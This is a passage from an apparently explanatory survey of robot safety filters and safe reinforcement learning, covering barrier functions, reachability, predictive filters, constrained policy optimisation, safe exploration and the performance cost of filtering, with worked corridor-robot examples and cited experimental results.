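The plan has to be long enough to reach a stop. Full braking from 1 m/s takes five steps, so a filter that planned only four steps ahead would find no plan, even in an empty corridor.

The safety argument resembles the one for Simplex. If the search finds a plan, the robot follows the plan's first command. If the search fails at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the old plan, which still leads to the terminal set. After N failures in a row, the robot has reached that set, and the simple controller takes over. A robot that starts with a valid plan therefore always has a safe option, provided its model is right.

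Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for model error by tightening the limits along the plan, because small errors add up as the prediction extends further ahead. In their test, a simulated motor had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright (180°) without overshooting 185°. The terminal set was "hanging nearly still", and the plan was 20 steps long. Their settings shrink the limits by about 38% at the last step. The program was still learning the model from data, and the filter also kept the plan to regions where the model was reliable enough. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the top without violating the limits, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same learner broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

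They prove that for every amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate some level of model error at a chosen probability of safety, but the theorem doesn't specify that level. For the pendulum, the researchers set the tightening by running random simulations, so the numbers in the demonstration depend partly on sampling.

### What each method needs

For the corridor robot with a known floor, all three methods give the same safe set. They differ in what the designer must supply and when the heavy computation happens.

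| | Control barrier function | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | a function h whose condition some available command can always satisfy | a definition of harm, and limits on commands and disturbances | a model that can run ahead of real time, and a terminal safe set |
| Work before the robot runs | finding h | solving an equation over the whole state space | choosing the terminal set and the tightening |
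| Work at each step | one small optimisation | looking up V and its slope | a search over a whole plan |
| What limits larger robots | nobody may know a suitable h | the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables | the search may not finish in time |

Engineers can combine these methods. For example, they can use reachability analysis to compute the barrier function h, or use a barrier function to define the terminal set of a predictive filter.

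### When the model is wrong

Every calculation so far has assumed a dry floor. Suppose a spill has reduced the real braking limit to 1 m/s². A person steps out of a doorway 0.75 m in front of the robot, which is moving at 1 m/s. The filter calculates that h is zero, meaning that the robot is at the edge of the safe set and can still stop 0.5 m from the person. The filter orders full braking at once, but the robot needs 0.5 m to stop instead of 0.25 m, so it stops only 0.25 m from the person.

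The guarantee failed because the model overstated the braking power. A better or more obedient task controller would not have helped, because from the first instant the filter replaced the task controller's commands with the best one available.

Barrier functions offer some protection against such errors. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or model error pushes a system out of the safe set, the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh requires h to rise, which drives the system back. But this works only if the robot can respond as strongly as the condition requires. A tenth of a second after the wet-floor robot starts to brake, its computed margin is about −5 cm and the formula requires braking at 2.2 m/s², which is more than the robot could manage even on a dry floor.

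A cautious setting can also hide the error, so a designer who tests only that setting might conclude that the model is correct. If the person had been standing still and the robot had approached at 1 m/s, the filter with α = 2 would have begun to slow it 1.25 m from the person. The robot would never have needed to brake much harder than 1 m/s², so it would have stayed half a metre away despite the spill. With α = 10, it would have held its speed until 0.85 m, which is too late on a floor where it must start braking at 1 m to keep that distance.

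The direct remedy is to build the error into the model. If the filter assumes braking of 1 m/s² everywhere, the robot is safe on both floors, but at 1.5 m the filter no longer lets it accelerate, whereas the dry-floor calculation allowed 1 m/s². This reduces performance whenever the floor is dry. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems whose true dynamics differ from the model.

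Predictive filters have a similar weakness. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation with softened limits. This optimisation always has a solution and steers the system back towards states from which the original filter works, so it can restore safety after a violation. They demonstrate it on numerical examples.

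A robot can also check its model as it runs. Bansal and colleagues describe a quadrotor that learned to fly under a reachability filter, even though the safety calculation treated it as a single moving point. The filter intervened at the edge of the safe set and when new measurements reduced confidence in the model. When the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance, the quadrotor retreated from it. The corridor robot could similarly compare each braking attempt with the prediction, but it would need to have braked on the wet patch before the person appeared.

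### When the sensors are slightly wrong

A camera or laser scanner never measures the state exactly, but the filter can allow for the error if its maximum size is known. Suppose the corridor robot's distance reading may be wrong by up to 10 cm. When the reading is 1.5 m, the true distance may be as little as 1.4 m, so the worst-case margin is 0.65 m instead of 0.75 m. The filter therefore lowers the highest permitted acceleration from 1.0 to 0.6 m/s².

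Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalise this. If the estimated state x̂ lies within a distance ε of the true one, the command must satisfy

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε(K₁ + K₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants K₁ and K₂ bound how quickly the other terms can change from one state to a nearby one. The penalty grows with the size of the command, because a larger command can do more damage when the robot is unsure of its state. With no sensing error, the formula reduces to the ordinary condition. The filter's optimisation becomes slightly harder but is still practical to solve at every step.

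The researchers tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. They gave its measured tilt a constant error of 0.2, presumably in radians, which would be about 11 degrees. The Segway left its safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter. The same thing happened when they replaced the tilt sensor with a program that had learned to estimate position and tilt from 800 labelled camera images. In the robust run with the camera, the largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so that run didn't quite meet the filter's assumption. The researchers also estimated the constants by sampling, so those are approximate.

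The theorem requires that each measurement correspond to only one state. A person hidden behind a trolley breaks this requirement, because the camera image is the same whether or not anyone is there. The theorem also requires a limit on the error in every state, whereas learned vision systems are usually evaluated by their average error. Dean and colleagues derive how densely the training data must cover each part of the safe set to keep the error small enough there. Engineers can use this result to decide where to collect more images.

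### Certificates that a network learns

If nobody can write down the safety function h and the grid is too large, a neural network can learn h from examples. But the network may label a dangerous state as safe, so a filter built on it could not guarantee safety. Two recent projects handle this problem differently.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a small network (two hidden layers of 32 units) to mark a region of states as safe. They then prove the same two conditions as for Simplex, that the region contains no harmful states and that it is invariant under the backup controller.

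Training alternates between finding mistakes and correcting them. Earlier work searched for single states that violated one of the two conditions. Clement and colleagues instead use a collection of decision trees to divide the state space into boxes and list the boxes that contain violations, aiming to cover a set share of all violations, such as 95%. They draw new training examples from these boxes. This search may miss some violations, so it can't prove that the conditions hold. Once it stops finding any, a separate verifier checks the whole region using mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, and returns either a proof or a counterexample.

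The two ways of finding mistakes were compared on five systems, with three training runs each. A state was judged safe if the backup controller could keep the system safe from there in a 100-step simulation. Coverage is the share of these states that the certificate also marks as safe.

| System | State variables | Coverage, single-state search | Coverage, enumeration | Average total time, single-state search | Average total time, enumeration |
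|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | none within 150 minutes | 61.6% | – | 1,729 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Three-joint arm near a wall | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on every system, though the times varied widely between runs. A certificate with low coverage can still be safe, but it makes the filter reject many harmless commands. For the cart, the filter treats more than half of the usable states as forbidden. The largest system has six state variables, far fewer than a humanoid.

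The team then used the racing car's certificate as a filter in a detailed physics simulation with a steering delay and disturbances. In five runs with random obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time and the filtered one never did, though five runs are too few to rule out a true crash rate as high as 45% with the filter. The filter overrode the controller about 58% of the time. On a real one-tenth-scale car, the same filter handled a new track with six obstacles.

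The backup controller, used alone, crashed in four of the five simulated runs, although the verifier had proved that it keeps the car in the certified region. The proof covers a simplified model in which the free space on either side of the car stays constant, but that space changes on a track with obstacles. The proof also leaves out the emergency brake that the filtered car had for states outside the certified region. The theorem assumes that a second network, which describes how the car moves under the backup controller, matches the real car exactly. The verifier removed one source of error, a wrong safety function, but the wet floor would make this filter fail, as it did the simple one.

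### Filters that adjust to their own mistakes

Exact verification isn't practical when the filter's input is a stream of camera images. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) accept that the learned safety function will sometimes be wrong and track how often. Their filter compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how safe the proposed command is. If the predicted safety is too low, a learned backup policy takes over.

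One step later, the filter can compare its prediction with an updated estimate based on the new image. It keeps a record of how far past predictions were too optimistic and subtracts an allowance from the next one. Adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for data that arrive in sequence, sets the size of the allowance through the rule

r(t+1) = r(t) + λ(r* − e(t))

Here r* is the error rate the designer will tolerate, and λ sets how quickly the filter adjusts. The term e(t) is 1 if the updated estimate fell below the prediction even after the allowance, and 0 otherwise. Each such miss lowers r, which increases the allowance. After enough misses, the filter hands control to the backup policy whatever the prediction is.

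By the theorem, the long-run share of misses approaches r*. One experiment used r* = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. With those settings and r starting at 0.2, the share must lie within about 2 percentage points of 20% over 1,000 steps, but it may be off by as much as 17 points over 100 steps. The guarantee therefore allows roughly one miss in five steps, and it doesn't rule out several misses in a row just as the robot reaches a person. It also applies to the learned estimate of safety, which may be wrong. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee and don't claim that the backup policy is safe.

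The experimenters tested the filter only in simulation. The first task was to steer a car past two obstacles to a goal, using overhead images. In 16 runs under the training conditions, the learned safety value fell below its threshold for an average of 1.2 steps per run with a fixed filter, and never with the adaptive one. When the experimenters randomly disturbed the steering, the average was 4.8 steps with the fixed filter and 1.7 with the adaptive one, out of about 600. Every run reached the goal the required five times.

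The second task was harder, with movable obstacles and more realistic dynamics. The results cover 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each filter. Without a filter, the car spent an average of 287 steps in states that the learned function rated unsafe. A fixed filter reduced this to 140, and the adaptive filter reduced it to 36 with r* = 0.2 and 20 with r* = 0.1. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter and only about one with any of the filters. Both tasks measure safety by the learned function's ratings, and the paper doesn't report how often the car hit an obstacle. An error in the learned function could therefore affect both the filter and its safety score.

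## How can a robot learn by trial without causing harm?

In *reinforcement learning*, a robot tries commands, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts its task controller to earn more reward. The finished controller may be safe even if the training was not. Suppose the corridor robot learns by trial how late it can brake. It could hit someone's legs while learning that braking 20 cm away is too late at 1 m/s. After enough such trials, it might never touch anyone again, and a test of the finished controller would show no contacts.

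Engineers can restore a robot's earlier software after a bad trial, but as Luo and colleagues note, this doesn't repair anything the robot has broken. Harm also slows learning. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a milk carton out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can try again.

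A safety filter can also run during training, but it needs a dynamics model or a known safe set, and engineers often use trial and error because they have neither.

### Limiting the average harm

The usual way to state the problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the available commands, the probability of each next state given the present state and command, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each kind of harm and a limit on that cost. With one kind of harm, the definition in Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), *Constrained Policy Optimization*, becomes:

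maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

J(π) is the average total reward that the policy π earns. C is the cost of one step, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and d is the limit. E is the average over all possible runs. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count less.

If the limit is an average of 0.01 collisions per run, ignoring the discount for now, the robot may hit someone in one run out of 100. At that rate, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of including at least one collision, and 1,000 runs would include about 10. The limit also permits a robot that hits no one in 9,999 runs and then hits people 100 times in the next.

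The discount loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 and ten commands a second, a collision 30 seconds into a run counts as 0.05 of a collision. A robot whose collisions all happened that late could collide in one of every five runs and still meet the limit of 0.01.

Setting d to zero would forbid any chance of a collision, but a learner that estimates its collision rate from its own runs can't confirm that the rate is zero. After 300 runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% per run, at 95% confidence.

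### Small steps near the limit

The definition specifies which final policies are acceptable but doesn't restrict what the robot does during training. Many algorithms penalize harm, raising the penalty while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it afterwards. Achiam and colleagues point out that these algorithms guarantee the robot will stay within the limit only once training has converged.

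Their own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), is designed to keep the cost within the limit at every update. The robot runs its current policy for a while, and the algorithm uses the recorded rewards and costs to estimate how small changes to the neural network would affect both. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no change meets both conditions, the algorithm ignores the reward and makes the change that reduces the cost fastest.

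The new policy has to stay close to the old one because the cost estimates come from states that the old policy visited. A very different policy might take the robot to places where nobody has measured the cost. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)²

δ is the permitted difference between the two policies, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, if the new policy chooses one command and the old policy chooses the rest. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can be up to 1,400 times ε. If ε is 0.001, the bound allows an extra 1.4 collisions per run, which is 140 times the limit in the example above. The paper also derives a stricter update that would never exceed the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

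The evidence for CPO therefore rests more on its experiments, which were all simulated. In one task, a four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. CPO kept violations near the allowed limit for most of the training, while an algorithm with an adjustable penalty for violations sometimes exceeded the limit. When the penalty was fixed at 1, the robot committed a huge number of violations, and when it was fixed at 5, the robot avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward.

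CPO tends to cause about as much harm as the limit allows, because more freedom usually brings more reward. A designer who sets the limit at 0.01 should expect harm of about 0.01.

### Trying only what nearby evidence supports

A more cautious learner tries a new setting only if earlier trials suggest it will be safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used this approach to tune a small commercial drone. They adjusted two numbers, called gains, which set how strongly the drone tilts in response to its speed and its distance from a target. In each five-second test, the drone had to move 1 metre, and its score depended on how quickly and smoothly it did so.

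Their program uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried setting from the scores of tried ones. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which is small next to a tried setting and grows with distance from it. The program works as follows:

1. Fly the drone with starting gains that are known to be stable, and record the score.
2. Calculate a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 10,000 combinations of gains.
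3. Mark a combination as safe if μ − 2σ is at least the minimum acceptable score.
4. Among the safe combinations, keep those that could turn out to be the best and those that could enlarge the safe region. A combination could enlarge the region if a good score there would let the program mark another combination as safe.
5. Fly the most uncertain of the combinations that remain, add its score to the data and go back to step 2.

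Suppose the minimum score is 0, and the program predicts 5 ± 1 for combination A, 4 ± 3 for B and 3 ± 4 for C, where each range covers two standard deviations. A and B count as safe, but C doesn't, because it might score −1. The program flies B because its prediction for B is less certain than its prediction for A. If B does well, the prediction for its neighbour C becomes more certain, and C may count as safe next time.

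The drone made 30 test flights, and none scored below the minimum. An ordinary tuning program of the same type would have started with the controller gains whose effects were most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

These results don't show that the risk was negligible. For a combination at the edge of the safe region, the rule leaves about a 2% chance that the true score is below the minimum, even if the statistical model is right. Thirty independent trials at that edge would have about an even chance of including one below the minimum. The program made many of its flights well inside the edge, so its risk was lower, but a single series of 30 flights can't measure that risk.

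The score is also only a stand-in for safety. Unstable drones score badly, so a minimum score excludes most settings that would cause a crash. But a drone could score well while flying into a person. The program also can't cross a band of bad settings to reach better ones. The method suits controllers with only a few adjustable numbers, because each added number multiplies the combinations. With 100 values for each gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations and five give 10 billion, and a neural network has thousands of weights or more.

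In 2017, the same three researchers and Matteo Turchetta extended the approach from a controller's settings to the robot's physical states. Their method learns a dynamics model with error bars and uses a *Lyapunov function*, a number that behaves like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. If the number falls at every step for all dynamics within the error bars, a robot that starts inside the bowl stays there and moves towards the bottom. The robot gathers data inside this certified region, which narrows the error bars and lets the method certify a larger region. The researchers used the method to train a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell. The method needs a controller that is already stable in some small region. It also checks the states on a grid, which becomes impractical for robots with many joints.

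### Keeping a way back

A robot can also get stuck without breaking any limit. Suppose a rover can drive down slopes of up to 30° but climb slopes of only up to 20°. If it drives into a crater whose sides all slope at 25°, it can't get out. It would be undamaged, but it would do no further work and learn nothing more.

The guarantees of many learning algorithms rely on *ergodicity*, the assumption that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that most physical systems would break before they had explored much under this assumption. They therefore require the robot to explore only where it can still get back, for instance to a home state. Their algorithm searches only some of the policies that meet this requirement, so it may miss a better safe one. In their experiments, which included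 exploring Martian terrain, it still explored better than classical methods.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this requirement with the statistical test used for the drone. The robot visits a new state only if the model predicts that the state is safe, a safe path leads there, and the robot can return from it to the states it already knew to be safe. It then goes to the state it can learn the most about. The starting region can be as small as a single state where the robot can stay put.

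### Learning when to hand over control

Recovery RL, the method that Thananjeyan and colleagues developed, resembles the Simplex architecture, but it learns both the switching rule and the backup controller. One policy learns the task and ignores safety. A second policy, the recovery policy, learns to reduce the risk of harm. A third network estimates that risk for each command that the task policy proposes:

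Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state counts as a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and command. If Q is above a threshold, the recovery policy takes over.

The discount factor γ determines how much a distant crash raises the estimate Q. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over if a crash is certain in 11 steps, where Q is 0.31, but not if it is 12 steps away, where Q is 0.28. At ten commands a second, this gives 1.1 seconds of warning, more than the half second the corridor robot needs to stop from 1 m/s.

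The risk estimate needs examples of harm before training starts. Engineers can get them by deliberately causing a few safety violations under supervision or by reusing records of earlier accidents. This is easy for a robot that has to avoid toppling blocks. Engineers can't collect examples of injuries to people in the same way, so they would have to rely on dummies or simulation.

In Recovery RL, whenever the recovery policy takes over, the task policy learns as if the command it proposed had led to the result. Otherwise it might keep proposing dangerous commands, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks did after learning from the backup's commands. Recovery RL teaches the task policy that such commands bring no progress, but perhaps not that they are dangerous, so the task policy may be unsafe without the recovery policy.

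In a 2020 comparison with five other methods, Recovery RL achieved a trade-off between successes and violations that was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's on six simulated tasks. The trade-off was three times better on a da Vinci research robot, a surgical system adapted for laboratories, which had to avoid obstacles using images from an overhead camera. These results show that the approach could work on a real robot with camera input, but they don't guarantee safety, because both the risk estimate and the recovery policy can be wrong.

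### When the robot or its surroundings change

All these methods rely on past trials to predict future ones. A worn part, a new load or a different floor can make that evidence misleading.

| Method | What it assumes | A change that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | recent runs predict the cost of the next policy | the floor becomes wet after the robot has recorded its runs |
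| Gaussian-process tuning | the same gains always give about the same score | the drone picks up a camera, so its earlier scores no longer apply |
| Certified stable region | the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars | a damaged motor responds in a way the data never showed |
| A way back | the return route stays open | loose sand covers the slope that the rover meant to climb |
| Recovery RL | new dangers resemble the recorded ones, and the recovery policy still works | a heavier tool makes the arm overshoot when it tries to retreat |

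For the drone, data from before the camera was added can be worse than no data, because they lead the program to make confident predictions about gains it has never tested with the camera. Engineers could delete the data and start again from the original gains, but those may make the drone unstable with the extra weight. The robot has to keep learning, but training a network on new conditions may erase what it learned about old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

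### Adapting on a real arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot arm that continued learning after it had trained in simulation. The simulator varied joint stiffness and damping and added sensor noise so that the policy would work under many conditions. Engineers usually stop updating such a policy when they install it, although the real arm has only one set of properties and these change with wear.

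The researchers' method separates the reward from the cost. If the cost is well above its limit, each update only reduces the cost, and if it is well below, each update only increases the reward. In between, the update serves both, after removing the parts in which they conflict. To prevent forgetting, the researchers use *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training objective:

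(λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ̃_i)²

Here θ̃_i is the value of a network weight at the end of the simulated training, and θ_i is its current value. F_i measures how strongly that weight affects the policy's choice of commands. Training can therefore change unimportant weights freely, but changes to important ones incur a large penalty.

In the first task, a KUKA arm had to move two joints to reach a target and hold still, without turning either joint too far. It adapted to four targets in turn, with 100 runs of up to ten seconds for each. When the updates used only the reward, the arm learned to move faster, overshot the targets and hit the joint limits. When they also used the cost, it slowed down or stayed away from a target close to a limit. Without EWC, the safer version became too specialised in its current target. Only the full method improved on the frozen policy's combined reward and cost over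 all four targets, but it adapted more slowly than the version without EWC.

In the second task, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box on a stand without hitting the stand. After 100 practice runs with the box in one position, the success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average collision cost fell from 0.1 to zero. These figures cover five repetitions of the training with different random choices. If the researchers tested the arm once per repetition, it went from one success in five to three in five, which could easily be chance.

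The only harms in these experiments were hitting joint limits and bumping against a stand. The method also assumes that the simulator's random variations cover every change to the real arm, and it cannot detect a change outside that range.

### Remembering a task is not the same as remembering safety

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods that reduce forgetting also preserve safety. In one simulation, a two-legged "cheetah" had to run within a speed limit of about 3.2 m/s. Every million time steps, the experimenters removed one of its legs or restored it. In another, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the experimenters measured harm as the mug's tilt in degrees.

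The table compares five of the eight methods, with results averaged over five training seeds. Forgetting is the performance a robot has lost when a task returns, relative to what it had gained by learning. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that ignores the cost. Cost-Fisher EWC protects the weights that mattered in low-cost situations, and Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

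| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

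Adding EWC to PPO reduced the arm's forgetting but not its cost. EWC preserves whatever the network has learned, including unsafe habits. Costs varied so much between runs that the differences among the first four methods mean little, but none of the four protected the mug well.

Safe EWC worked well on the cheetah and on a similar four-legged robot, where it had the lowest cost of all the methods. On the arm, it cut the success rate from 88% to 14%. A mug lying on its side adds 90 to the cost at each time step, which results in a penalty of 450 points, so the arm may have learned that doing very little is safest. Another method had an even lower cost on the arm, but its success rate was 1%.

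The researchers also tried adding the cost penalty directly to the network's training objective instead of subtracting it from the reward. They suggest the penalty was too weak there. But the published results match those of PPO with EWC to every digit, so the penalty may have had no effect. This would happen if the program treated the recorded costs as numbers that don't depend on the network's weights.

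The costs around each change of task are more worrying for robots that keep learning. Under CPO, the arm's cost jumped when it moved from the tap to the button, and again when the button task came round a second time, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same throughout. A safety filter would keep such a rule outside the network, where further training can't erase it, but the filter's dynamics model could still go out of date.

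Coursey and colleagues told the learning algorithms when each task changed, which EWC needs to know to save the old weights. A missing leg is easy to notice, but when a gripper pad wears smooth over several months, there is no clear moment when the task changes.

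## How much performance does safety cost?

A safety filter can reduce a robot's performance by blocking harmless commands, or by making the task controller learn more slowly or learn a worse way of doing its job. It can also create new failures, such as a robot that stops in front of an obstacle and never moves again. Recent work traces much of the lost performance to poor filters, though many engineers regard it as an unavoidable result of making a robot safe.

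### Refusing harmless commands

Suppose the corridor robot is 1.5 m from the person and must stay at least 0.5 m away, so it has 1 m in which to stop. Its highest safe speed is √(2a) m/s, where a is its braking in m/s². That is 2 m/s if the robot brakes at 2 m/s², and 1.41 m/s if it brakes at 1 m/s². If the designers assume braking of 1 m/s² because the floor might be wet, the filter also blocks speeds between 1.41 and 2 m/s on a dry floor, where they are safe.

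A perfect filter would refuse a command only if it left the robot no safe way to continue. Nobody can compute that test exactly for most robots, so it is hard to tell how often a real filter refuses too much. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* offers a statistical measure. Like the predictive filters described earlier, its filter passes a command only if it finds a safe plan for what comes next, but it searches by simulating N random plans. The filter refuses a harmless command when all N draws miss the safe plans, so the designer chooses N to make this unlikely:

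N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

Whenever the filter intervenes, the chance that a new random plan would be safe is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 plans.

The researchers placed a simulated robot at every point of a fine grid among round obstacles and counted the points where the filter intervened. With 757 plans, the filter intervened at 4,672 points. A rival filter, which drew its plans from around a single best guess, intervened at 5,730. Giving the first filter ten times as many plans only reduced its count to 4,549, so where the plans were drawn from mattered more than how many there were.

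This also limits what the bound means, because ε refers only to the plans that the filter tends to draw. A filter that almost always draws plans that swerve right can satisfy the bound and still refuse a command that is safe only if the robot swerves left. The paper acknowledges that the bound is not an absolute measure of how restrictive the filter is.

In a second simulation, a learned controller steered five vehicles across an intersection without traffic lights. It caused collisions in 15 of 100 test cases. The filter prevented all 15 but intervened in 38 cases, 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway. A safe plan presumably existed in each of those 23 cases, and the filter's search missed it.

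### Learning behind a filter

A robot that trains behind a filter never finds out what the refused commands would have done, which might hold back its learning. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not reduce what the robot achieves in the long run. They compare a controller that learns and runs inside a filter with the best controller that never causes harm. The theorem has four main premises:

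- The filter is perfect. It passes every command that keeps the robot in the largest possible safe set, and replaces every other command with one that does.
- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The dynamics and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

The proof treats the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. If the corridor robot proposes to accelerate at the edge of the safe set, the filter makes it brake. To the learning algorithm, "accelerate" is then another command that makes the robot brake. Every command is safe with the filter in place, and an algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it, provided it still explores enough.

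Let φ(s, a) be the command that reaches the motors when the controller proposes a in state s. The best achievable long-run reward V satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

where r is the reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. As a runs through every possible proposal, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe commands. None is missing, because the filter passes each of them unchanged, and no other command gets through. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe commands alone, which defines the best safe controller. The equation has only one solution, so the two long-run rewards are equal.

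Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. A small car had to reach a goal among four pillars, or drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the surrounding walls. One filter simulated each proposed command followed by a retreat, and let the command through only if the car could come to rest safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two learning methods tested without a filter.

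Both filtered versions scored at least as well as the unfiltered methods by the end of training. On the circle task, the car with the simulated retreat learned fastest and scored highest, probably because it wasted no attempts hitting the wall. But nobody knows the best possible score on these tasks, so the experiments can't show how close any of the controllers came to it.

The theorem compares the robot only with other safe controllers, so it leaves out the time the robot loses by having to keep half a metre from people. It also doesn't cover how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work, or robots whose dynamics change as their motors wear.

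The premise of a perfect filter is the hardest to meet. If the corridor filter assumes 1 m/s² of braking, the robot cannot go faster than 1.41 m/s, however much it trains. The same proof then shows only that the robot can do as well as the stricter filter allows. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing one term from a learned filter's training made the filter more restrictive. It still kept a simulated cart and pole safe, but the task controller performed worse as a result.

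### Learning to work with the filter

Engineers can also train a controller without a filter and add one afterwards. Such a controller may keep proposing commands that the filter overrides, and Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made the system oscillate. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with a game between two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots. Each robot tries to reach the line at the opponent's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately.

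Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task controller with that filter in place, against current and past versions of its opponents. The researchers compared S2C with four other training methods, each with and without the same filter added at the end. The table shows three of those four methods, in the symmetric game and in a version where one robot attacks and the other defends. Each row covers 31,200 simulated games for each version of the game.

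| Training method | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: games without a violation | Attack and defence: games won | Attack and defence: games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Run ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
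| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Same, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, the late filter made the robots safer but barely changed how often they won. In the attack and defence game, it reduced the share of wins by 10 to 22 percentage points for the three methods in the table. Fewer violations don't fully explain S2C's advantage, because the adjustable-penalty robot with a late filter was slightly safer in the symmetric game but won far less often. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to practice. Their robots learned to feint and turn sharply in ways that rarely triggered the filter.

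They also extend the theorem of Oh and colleagues to games. Suppose both players have perfect filters. If neither can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The result doesn't cover a reckless opponent or an imperfect filter like S2C's, with which the robot still committed a violation in about one game in ten.

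A real robot then played against a human, with ten rounds in each role. The S2C robot scored in seven rounds as attacker and stopped the human in seven as defender, with three violations in total. The next best robot scored in five and stopped the human in six, with six violations. These differences could easily be chance, and the researchers didn't test the other methods with a late filter on the real robot, so the trials can't isolate the benefit of training with one. A robot trained with Constrained Policy Optimization committed no violations as defender, but it stopped the human in none of its ten rounds because it moved passively and never challenged them.

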